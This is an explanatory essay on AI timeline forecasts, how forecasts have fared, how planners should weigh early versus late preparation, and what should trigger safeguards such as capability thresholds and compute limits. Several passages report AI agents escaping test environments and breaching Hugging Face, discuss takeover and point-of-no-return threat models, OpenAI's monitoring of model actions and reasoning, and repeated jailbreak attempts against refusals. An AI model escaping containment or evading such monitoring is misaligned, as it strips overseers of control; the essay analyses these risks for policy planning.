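| AI better than top experts at 90% of non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | Median 2050 |
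| Every occupation automatable | AI researchers, December 2024 | Median 2098 |

Different definitions explain only some of the differences in the table. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding as the panel's version of AGI, yet the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds of arriving by a date more than twenty years before the panel's median. The two groups therefore disagree about how fast AI will improve. The panel answered before METR's study appeared, but Lifland also gave his 2030 median before then.

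The November forecast rests partly on simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 if it keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research. Most of the methods draw on the same recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. If Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or if METR misjudged the speed-up, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. Mowshowitz agrees with shortening the forecasts but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

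### Capability, deployment and social transformation

Even with a fixed definition, "when AI arrives" can refer to any of the three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish: when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it transforms society. The third stage begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

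The gaps between the stages can be long, as they were for electricity in factories. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI might help deploy itself, so planners shouldn't assume the gaps will be as long as they were for earlier technologies.

Different dangers arise at different stages. A model can escape from a test environment before it is released, and the agents that breached Hugging Face were still being tested. Criminals usually can't use a model until it is deployed, unless they steal it. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear requires AI to take over work across society, so most of it would happen in the last stage. A government that watched employment figures might plan well for unemployment but still notice a loss of control far too late.

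Most of the forecasts in the table concern the first stage. The Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside a company for months before the public heard of it, and the company could use it to build a stronger system during that time.

### The point of no return

A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results, *‘high level machine intelligence’ (HLMI) and ‘full automation of labor’ (FAOL)*, argues that we can learn little about extinction from such milestones, because AI could kill everyone before machines could do every task or occupation. In the survey's December 2024 round, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. But the question had no deadline, so the answer measures how worried researchers are, not when they expect the danger to begin.

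In a 2020 essay, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argued that people trying to reduce AI risk should care most about the day they lose the ability to reduce it much further. He called this the point of no return and thought it might come years before superhuman AGI or any visible takeover. AI-powered persuasion, for example, might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on what to do.

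Theft is a more concrete example. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Before the theft, the US government could hold the technology back by restricting a few American companies. Afterwards, it would also need China's cooperation, so people would have lost one of their best options without anything visible happening.

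The point of no return also depends on who is acting. A campaigner who needs three years to get a law passed reaches it long before a president who can order a data centre to shut down. Two people could agree about everything AI will do and still give different dates, because one has more power than the other.

Mowshowitz separates several events that people conflate: the development of a capability, its effects on the physical world, the point of no return, the moment when humans no longer play a real part in AI research, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. Conflating them makes warnings ambiguous. In November 2026 Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer control its future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that some people use such language as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something milder, such as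 gradual disempowerment. Lifland's sentence also gives no probability, so it cannot be scored as a forecast.

Helen Toner's phrase "timelines till things get crazy" is vaguer still. It suits a planner who cares about upheaval, whether or not the system behind it counts as AGI. But "crazy" has no agreed threshold. Someone could reasonably argue that things got crazy in September 2026, when OpenAI's president announced the AGI era and AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, even though most people still went to work as usual.

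The point of no return has a clearer meaning, but it may be just as hard to observe. Historians still disagree about when the First World War became unavoidable, even though they have access to the archives. People trying to judge whether they could still change course on AI would lack much of the evidence, because AI companies would keep it private.

### Forecasts of dangerous abilities

Forecasts of particular abilities are easier to check. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of biological risk from language models. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems.

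Most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, the test's developer, checked OpenAI's o3, they found that it already had. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, within months of the forecasts, so most of them were wrong by at least five years about an ability the experts considered important.

Taken literally, their answers mean that the risk had already risen fivefold. Over five years, 0.3% a year adds up to about 1.5%, and 1.5% a year to about 7.3%. But the experts may have been imagining a model far more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be. Active Site's trial later that year found no clear benefit for novices doing real laboratory work. An expert who saw both results might still believe that practical ability raises the risk, but stop treating that test as proof of the ability. The experts' median estimate fell back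 to 0.4% a year when they assumed mandatory screening of DNA orders and better protection of the models.

In March 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, spreading copies of themselves, and reasoning about their own situation, and found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. They also commissioned professional forecasters to predict when models would do well on these tests. The median dates fell between 2025 and 2029, depending on the capability.

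The comparison is clearest for hacking. The 2024 tests included exercises in which the designers had planted flaws for the model to find. By late 2026 GPT-6 Astra could get through a simulated company network with no planted route, so the forecasters certainly did not date this ability too early. The evidence on self-copying is less clear. AI agents have broken out of test environments and taken over other people's computers, but that is not the same as obtaining money and machines and keeping copies of themselves running. Overall, the forecasts look reasonable, though their five-year range made them more likely to be right. They also predicted test results, not how much harm a model with those scores would do.

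Saeri and colleagues asked experts directly about harm, without requiring AGI to come first. In late 2025, their 272 experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual, equivalent to almost 5% a year. Their definition of catastrophe was much broader than the biological study's, since it included any loss of more than $100 billion, so the two numbers don't directly conflict.

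The experts' answers are harder to believe when put together. They gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks they considered, and more than 5% to the other six. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least

1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6 ≈ 0.89.

The risks are not independent. A single AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several headings, which would lower the combined risk. But the overlap would have to be very large for the combined risk to stay near 21.5%. The experts may have overestimated small probabilities, as people often do when they consider a long list of bad outcomes one at a time.

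### How the forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. He also assessed his own predictions, which were more bullish than most but still usually too slow.

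| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: median about 2054 | September 2026 |
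| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: small so far | Small so far |

The misses are large, but they reflect fewer separate errors than it appears. Progress in mathematics, programming and revenue all depends on how fast models improve in general, so a forecaster who misjudged that rate would miss on all three. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often picked a number halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. The faster trend continued, but if it had stopped, the same forecasters might now look too optimistic.

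An older worry is that people always place AGI a comfortable distance away. Sarma and colleagues describe research, based on limited data, suggesting that forecasters tend to put it 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. AI Impacts' surveys don't fit this pattern well. In 2016 the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 it was 18 years away. Researchers were changing their minds about AI, not just pushing the date back as time passed.

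Naam thinks forecasters who rely on benchmarks have overestimated AI's progress on real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend had predicted. Todd, however, considers *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace overall. Both can be right, because *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI could do alone on messy tasks but underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

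### From errors about abilities to errors about harm

A forecast of harm by a certain date combines a judgement about when an ability will arrive with one about how likely harm is once it has arrived. Todd's scores are evidence only about the timing. If an ability arrives five years early, the harm that depends on it can begin five years early too, so past underestimates of AI's abilities are a good reason to make forecasts of danger earlier. They don't show whether 1.5% a year is the right figure for the risk of harm once the ability exists.

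The economic forecasts are weak evidence of an error in the other direction. Most forecasters expected modest progress and small economic effects. Progress was rapid but the effects were still small, so each gain in ability has so far changed the economy less than they might have thought. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania similarly thinks that people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been correct, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. If ability leads to harm as slowly as it leads to growth, forecasters could expect catastrophe too early even when they underestimate how fast AI will improve.

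But economic growth is a poor guide to when misuse or loss of control might begin. Misuse doesn't have to wait for businesses to adopt AI, and loss of control could happen inside a single company. Forecasters' good records on ordinary questions don't settle the matter either. In a tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

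These forecasts will take a long time to test. If the true risk of a large human-caused epidemic is 1.5% a year, the chance of ten years without one is 86%. If the risk is 0.3% a year, the chance is 97%. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore barely help anyone decide between the two figures, even though one is five times the other. The forecasts that Saeri and colleagues collected are easier to test as a group, because a combined risk close to 90% would be hard to reconcile with no AI catastrophe by late 2030.

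Forecasters could check their accuracy sooner by asking about smaller, more frequent harms, such as AI-assisted attacks that close a hospital or cost a company more than $100 million. A record on these questions would at least show whether people tend to overestimate how readily AI's abilities lead to damage. The questions would need to define "AI-assisted" carefully. The Binance theft would easily have passed the $100 million threshold, but investigators and security experts still disagree about how much of it to attribute to AI.

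## Which date to plan for

A government that gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2042, and gets its safeguards ready for that year, has an even chance of being too late. Turchin therefore argues that planners need the earliest plausible date, not the median. He compares the problem to a bridge that may collapse, where the people crossing need to know how soon it could fall rather than the average time until it does.

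Planning for the earliest date dangerous AI could exist requires a probability cut-off, because almost any date is possible if tiny probabilities count. Turchin suggested using the date by which dangerous AI has a 5% chance of existing. He put that date in 2022, based on a 2017 survey of AI researchers in which the chance of human-level AI rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year from 2018. The abstract of his 2021 update uses a 10% cut-off and puts the date before 2030.

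Few people think AGI arrived in 2022. That doesn't refute Turchin, because events with a 5% chance usually don't happen, but it does show the drawback of such an early cut-off. A planner who adopts it will usually be ready years too soon, and staying ready for those years costs money.

### The cost of being early and the cost of being late

Suppose a safeguard costs E for each year it is ready before the danger arrives. E includes salaries, compliance and the value of whatever else the money could have bought. Each year the danger exists without the safeguard causes a loss of L. Let p be the probability that the danger arrives before the safeguard is ready.

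Now suppose the planner considers getting ready slightly later. With probability 1 − p the danger has still not arrived, and the delay saves money at the rate E. With probability p it has arrived, and the delay adds harm at the rate L. Delay pays as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected harm, so the total expected cost is lowest where the two are equal:

p × L = (1 − p) × E, which gives p = E / (E + L).

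This is a standard result in statistics. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) gives the general form, in which some point of the distribution other than the median is a better forecast when forecasting too high and forecasting too low are not equally harmful. According to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), the same reasoning applies to electricity grid operators deciding how much reserve power to hold.

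If being a year late is as bad as being a year early, p is one half and the median is the right date. If being late is nine times as bad, the planner should accept only a 10% chance of it. Turchin's 5% is right for someone who thinks being late is 19 times as bad. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3. Delaney was asking where effort would achieve most, not using this formula, and calls the answer very simplistic. When the formula is applied to both proposals, Turchin's ratio is about eight times Delaney's.

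The table uses two invented forecasts to show how this affects a start date. Each year means the start of that year, and the safeguard takes four years to build.

| A late year, compared with an early one | Acceptable chance of being late | AGI: be ready by | AGI: start in | First dangerous capability: be ready by | First dangerous capability: start in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 2042 | 2038 | 2034 | 2030 |
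| 2.3 times as bad | 30% | 2035 | 2031 | 2031 | 2027 |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 2031 | 2027 | 2029 | 2025 |
| 19 times as bad | 5% | 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2024 |

Two planners could agree on every probability in the table and still have start dates 13 years apart. One who prepares for AGI and thinks starting too early is as bad as starting too late can wait until 2038. One who prepares for the first dangerous capability and thinks starting too late is nine times as bad as starting too early should have started in 2025.

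Planning for the first dangerous capability instead of AGI moves the start by eight years in the top row but by only two years in each of the bottom two rows. The early dates are close together because both forecasts begin from the present and give some probability to the next few years. So the more a planner fears being late, the less it matters whether the danger begins with AGI or before it. This wouldn't hold for a planner who was sure that AGI was decades away.

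Several of the start dates have already passed. A government that starts in January 2027 will finish its safeguard in 2031, and there is a 30% chance that the dangerous capability will arrive before then. If the safeguard took two years to build instead of four, the chance of the capability arriving first would be 10%. For a planner who is already late, building the safeguard faster may help more than improving the forecast.

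### Where the formula fails

The formula treats two years of lateness as twice as bad as one. That may be reasonable for a rise in cybercrime, but with a catastrophe that nobody can undo, being a week late could be as bad as being a decade late. Turchin's own argument concerns such a catastrophe. He assumes that AI without adequate safety theory kills everyone, so planning for the median date means everyone dies in half of all cases.

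Suppose the planner loses a fixed amount K if the danger arrives before the safeguard is ready, however short the gap. Putting off readiness by a year saves E but risks K, so the delay is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger arrives during that year is below E / K. If K is 100 times E, the safeguard should be in place before the yearly chance reaches 1%. In the invented forecast, the dangerous capability already has a 5% chance of arriving in 2027, so the planner would want the safeguard now.

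K should also reflect the chance that the danger arrives and no catastrophe follows. If only one unprepared arrival in five would end in catastrophe, K is a fifth as large and the cut-off rises to 5% a year. Turchin, however, cites an argument that even the smallest risk of global catastrophe is unacceptable. No date is early enough by that standard, since AGI had a 0.003% chance of arriving the next day according to his survey figures. He stopped short of this conclusion because haste can do damage. He thought a rushed attempt to ban AI would probably fail and would set back slower work on alignment.

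The formula also assumes that a safeguard stays ready once it is built, but safety tests go out of date. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects that its designers meant to be difficult. Three years later GPT-4 scored 86%, and the leading models have since bunched together in the high 80s. If a test lasts two years and is ready five years early, it will be out of date when it is needed. The planner therefore has to pay for a team that keeps writing new tests, which raises E but also gives the government people who can respond to a danger they did not expect.

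Preparation can also change the date. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that companies tried to keep. A forecast of early AGI may likewise attract the money and talent that bring it about. When Turchin first published his paper in 2019, reviewers advised him to take out his dates in case they encouraged states to pursue AI. A safeguard that slows development, by contrast, makes AGI arrive later. So a planner needs two forecasts, one for each choice. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask how their dates would change under different policies.

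Finally, planners can change the date they plan for. Delaney points out that moving from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse, because a planner who turns out to have more time can use it to make a new plan. A government can cancel a four-year programme after the first year if the danger recedes, but it can't recover a year it spent waiting. Starting early therefore has a smaller downside than the formula suggests, at least for measures that a government can stop without much loss.

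### The dispute about the costs

A planner can use the formula only after deciding how large E and L are, and people disagree about both. Sarma and colleagues set out the argument on each side.

The case for giving short timelines extra weight is that preparing too late would do much more damage than preparing too early. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and governments may regulate in a panic. If it arrives in 2050 and preparation began in the 2020s, the apparent downside is that a country trained experts and built ways to test and monitor AI earlier than it had to, though it could use all of these anyway.

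The opposing argument is that excessive caution does harm that is harder to see. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present ones. Premature rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source development, and hinder people who want to use AI for defence. They may also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. A planner who only has to point to a possible catastrophe can defend almost any amount of spending.

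The two sides mostly have different measures in mind, so both can be right. Training evaluators early is cheap, while a strict licensing law could be expensive every year it is in force, so no single percentile suits every measure. If a measure is worth its cost even without a catastrophe, E is zero or negative and the planner should start at once, whatever the forecast. For an expensive measure, the argument against starting early is a serious one, and anyone who wants the measure early should say how much worse it would be to have it late.

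Sarma and colleagues reach a similar position. They favour measures that are useful whether AI transforms the world in 2030 or 2050, and they think support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. For security, they favour planning for the shorter plausible timelines. They think help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, but only if governments have already built the system to deliver it. Their examples of cheap preparation are convincing, but they don't put numbers on either kind of cost, so their preference for early dates in security is a judgement.

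### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on early and late work

Even with a fixed date in mind, a planner has to decide what to do first. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave one reason to wait and several to start early. The reason to wait is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help against it. Someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safer and then find that developers had chosen another kind or would have solved the problem anyway.

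Some work gains value by coming early:

- **Course setting.** The sooner people discover that they are working on the wrong problem, the less effort they waste.
- **Self-improvement.** Someone who learns a skill early has more years in which to use it.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting others may produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some tasks have stages that people must complete in order, as builders need one storey of a skyscraper before they can begin the next.

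Ord was least certain about serial depth. He guessed that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much if done immediately rather than later, while recruiting people or finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much. He recommended about a decade of such groundwork, followed by more direct research on particular risks.

That advice assumed that roughly human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord was relying on a survey whose median date was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. The decade of groundwork ended in 2024. Ord's own median for AI able to take over the world is now 2038, so his reason for putting off direct research is much weaker than it was.

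Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that uncertainty about the date favours more direct work now. Only people working today can help make AI safe if it arrives early, while many others will have had time to contribute if it arrives late. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort spent on it. On that assumption, if a problem will receive ten times as much effort in total, an extra year of work on it does a tenth as much good.

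He compared work for a world where AI arrives within 20 years with work for one where it arrives 20 to 70 years away. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and he used the medians. They thought the early world only 0.22 times as likely as the later one. But they thought present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, because people can see the near future more clearly, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much effort. The value of work for the early world, relative to work for the later one, is then

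0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3.

A second model led to the opposite conclusion. It assumed that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in effort now leaves total effort 1% higher from then on. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far, and the colleagues thought the later problem had received three times as much. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66, which makes work for the later world about one and a half times as valuable as work for the earlier one.

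Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the models and leaned slightly towards the early world. The estimates are too uncertain to support more than that. Each came from five to eight people at one institute, and the first model gives anything from about 0.12 to about 150 when all its inputs are set to the lowest or highest value anyone suggested. The more durable result is that a less likely scenario can still deserve more effort. Many forecasters would now give his early period, which ends in 2035, a much higher probability. More people also work on AI safety now than in 2015, so the early world is less neglected.

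Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group, warns against focusing too much on early dates. Longer timelines give people more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem, and give societies a better chance of avoiding other disasters, such as a few people using AI to seize power. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than by 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later case would do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the earlier one. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and officials may well manage the larger reduction, but funders probably can't, because new projects need time before they can use large sums.

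A career decision shows how sensitive such conclusions are to their assumptions. An essay in the newsletter Multiplier compares starting a policy job in 2027 with first taking a two-year degree that makes each later year of work 40% more effective until 2036. It uses a rough guess by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, about when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI. He puts 15% of their importance before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036. Starting work at once then scores 15 + 45 = 60, and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. But if work before 2029 achieves three times as much, because so few people are doing it and the problem is easier to see, starting at once scores (3 × 15) + 45 = 90 and the degree still scores 63. The essay concedes that its multipliers, which decide the result, may be totally wrong.

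### Measures that take years

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord offers a forecast with an 80% chance that the arrival date is between three and 100 years away. He thinks nobody can responsibly plan for a single date within such a range. Ministers who hear that experts are uncertain may feel free to pick the date they like best, and he compares them to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. He also warns against waiting until the experts agree, because by then only the crudest responses will be possible. He wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival.

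Ord also thinks that people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting slower projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he said that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but that one with ten times the impact would still be the better choice. People avoid such projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work pointless. Ord considers that feeling a poor guide, since a good decision can still turn out badly. He would rather people prepare for different dates than all prepare for the same one.

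The next table combines the rule about costs with the time each measure takes, using the invented AGI forecast from above. The lead times are rough, but some are based on experience. The UK's AI Security Institute took five months to build its hardened test network, and Ord recalls that AI governance was barely a field ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners.

| Lead time | Examples | Start if a 50% chance of being late is acceptable | Start if only 10% is acceptable |
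|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | A difficult new safety test; an emergency plan for restricting access to a model | Mid-2041 | Mid-2030 |
| Two years | Training specialist evaluators | 2040 | 2029 |
| Five years | Retraining and unemployment systems that need new laws; foundational research | 2037 | 2026 |
| Ten years | A new research field; a treaty between rivals | 2032 | 2021 |

The quick measures often depend on the slow ones. A government can order a company to restrict a model within days, but only if a law gives it that power and it employs people who can tell which models are dangerous. Extra money doesn't always speed up the slow measures, because legislators, treaty negotiators and students also need time.

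Claim (c), that there is no need to prepare until AGI is close, is therefore reasonable for some measures. If a safeguard takes six months to build, costs a lot to maintain and would soon be out of date, building it now is probably a waste. Ord's nearsightedness argument and the case against overweighting short timelines both support waiting to build it. But Ord's argument also supports an early start on developing people, institutions and general knowledge, which (c) would postpone.

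Claim (c) fails as a general rule even for a planner who accepts claim (a), that no AI catastrophe can happen before AGI, and who thinks being late is no worse than being early. On the invented forecast, that planner should begin a ten-year measure in 2032, a decade before the median date for AGI.

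## What should trigger safeguards

Some safeguards are easy enough to keep running all the time. Others, such as halting a training run or limiting who can use a model, are so disruptive that few people will accept them until something justifies them, so someone has to decide in advance what should trigger them. The main proposals are the arrival of AGI, a particular dangerous ability, and general ability beyond some limit. Lawmakers mostly use a fourth trigger, the amount of computation used to train a model, because developers can measure it.

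| Trigger | Can people observe it? | How early does it act? | How does it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Only if they agree on a definition and a test | Possibly after the first dangerous abilities | Interested parties declare it or deny it |
| A particular ability | Yes, by testing a model | Before release, sometimes during development | Tests miss the ability, or nobody tests for it |
| General ability | Partly, through indirect measures | Possibly before a model learns to use tools | A specialised system stays under the limit |
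| Training compute | Yes, by the developer | Before training starts | More efficient software makes the limit out of date |

### A contract that depended on AGI

The best-known use of AGI as a trigger was in a commercial contract. Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019, and their agreement gave Microsoft certain rights only until AGI arrived. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a revised version under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those research rights had already expired in 2030. The panel was a sensible addition, because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration that would hurt Microsoft.

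In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged (Willison, 2026). Two months later they amended the agreement again, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or say outright that the clause has gone. Simon Willison, a software developer, takes the new wording to mean that it has, and for the payments it is hard to read any other way. Microsoft's parallel announcement presents the change as giving both companies certainty.

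Two companies with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake had therefore replaced an AGI trigger with a date. Five months later, Greg Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and the payments did not depend on whether he was right. A safety rule that took effect at AGI would be just as hard to apply, but the incentive would be reversed, because a company that had to stop at AGI would have good reason to deny having built it.

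Governments would also have to decide how to respond to a declaration of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an imaginary US president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government help because it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

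Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a major advantage favoured an aggressive response, even if it bypassed normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. The same announcement could therefore lead one government to speed up and another to slow down. Participants also had to judge whether the company's technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

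*January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a discussion that points to a different kind of trigger. Participants thought benchmark-based definitions were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or affect military outcomes.

### From a test to a safeguard

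A capability threshold is a predetermined level of a specific ability at which particular safeguards are required. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all base their safety frameworks on such thresholds, and Sarma and colleagues point out that none of the three companies waits for general intelligence before requiring safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of model capability. When a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying it. When a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also do so during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards are needed.

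GPT-6 Astra was the first model to go through the whole process for hacking:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Models under test had breached Hugging Face | Paused some advanced training for two weeks and tightened security |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools |
| 28 August | New security requirements were in place | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
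| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Planned to limit access to its most advanced hacking abilities |
| 3 September | Its safeguards were, in its own judgement, sufficient | Released Astra |

OpenAI's threshold took effect before the company had proof of danger. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the possible danger the day after OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule it out. Testers then spent more than three weeks gathering evidence. The model, Astra, had scored 100% on an existing benchmark, but OpenAI worried that it had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a test from more recent software flaws and asked experts to assess Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system.

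The safeguards had to cover both misuse and loss of control. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests that tried to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A determined attacker could still have good odds by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses separate software to spot misuse and watches for suspicious accounts. But the risk from repeated attempts explains why the company didn't rely on refusals alone and at first limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers.

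OpenAI monitors its models' actions and, where it can, their reasoning to guard against loss of control. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

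In this case a threshold led to action, but the Hugging Face breach exposed a gap. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not designated any earlier model as Critical, so the breach came from models below the level at which the framework required safeguards during development. OpenAI believes the protections on its public products would have prevented the breach, but it was not using them where the danger arose.

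OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is also rewriting the framework.

Anthropic's framework ties stricter "AI Safety Levels" to particular abilities. One threshold concerns help with biological and other weapons, and led to the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Another concerns automated AI research. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to alert the company before a model reaches one.

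The companies don't always track the same abilities. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. A model that was very good at changing people's minds could therefore trigger safeguards at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

### What the law counts

AI laws in the European Union, California and New York set their initial thresholds by the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU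 threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses the 10^26 threshold.

California's law uses a compute threshold to determine which companies have obligations, but not when a model is too dangerous to release. Large developers choose their own capability thresholds for identifying catastrophic risk and must explain them in a published safety framework.

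A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts, so a compute threshold can trigger safeguards before the finished model can be tested. But Sarma and colleagues call this trigger crude. The same amount of compute can produce models of very different ability, developers may design their training to stay just below the threshold, and outsiders often can't check the compute figures.

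A fixed limit also weakens with time. Suppose, for illustration, that better software cuts the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 calculations today would need about 10^25 in two years, and California's limit would no longer cover it. Lawmakers could keep lowering the limit, but it would cover more and more small developers, most of whom are building nothing dangerous.

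### Limits on general ability

The Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement includes no test for whether a particular project falls under the ban.

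MIRI's draft treaty, published the following month, is far more precise. Because nobody knows exactly which system could defeat humanity, the treaty sets its limit well below the level MIRI fears. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, require countries to monitor large collections of AI chips, and restrict research that would make AI more capable. California's compute threshold is a hundred times higher. The treaty's limits would apply much earlier than a ban triggered by superintelligence, but they would also stop a lot of harmless work.

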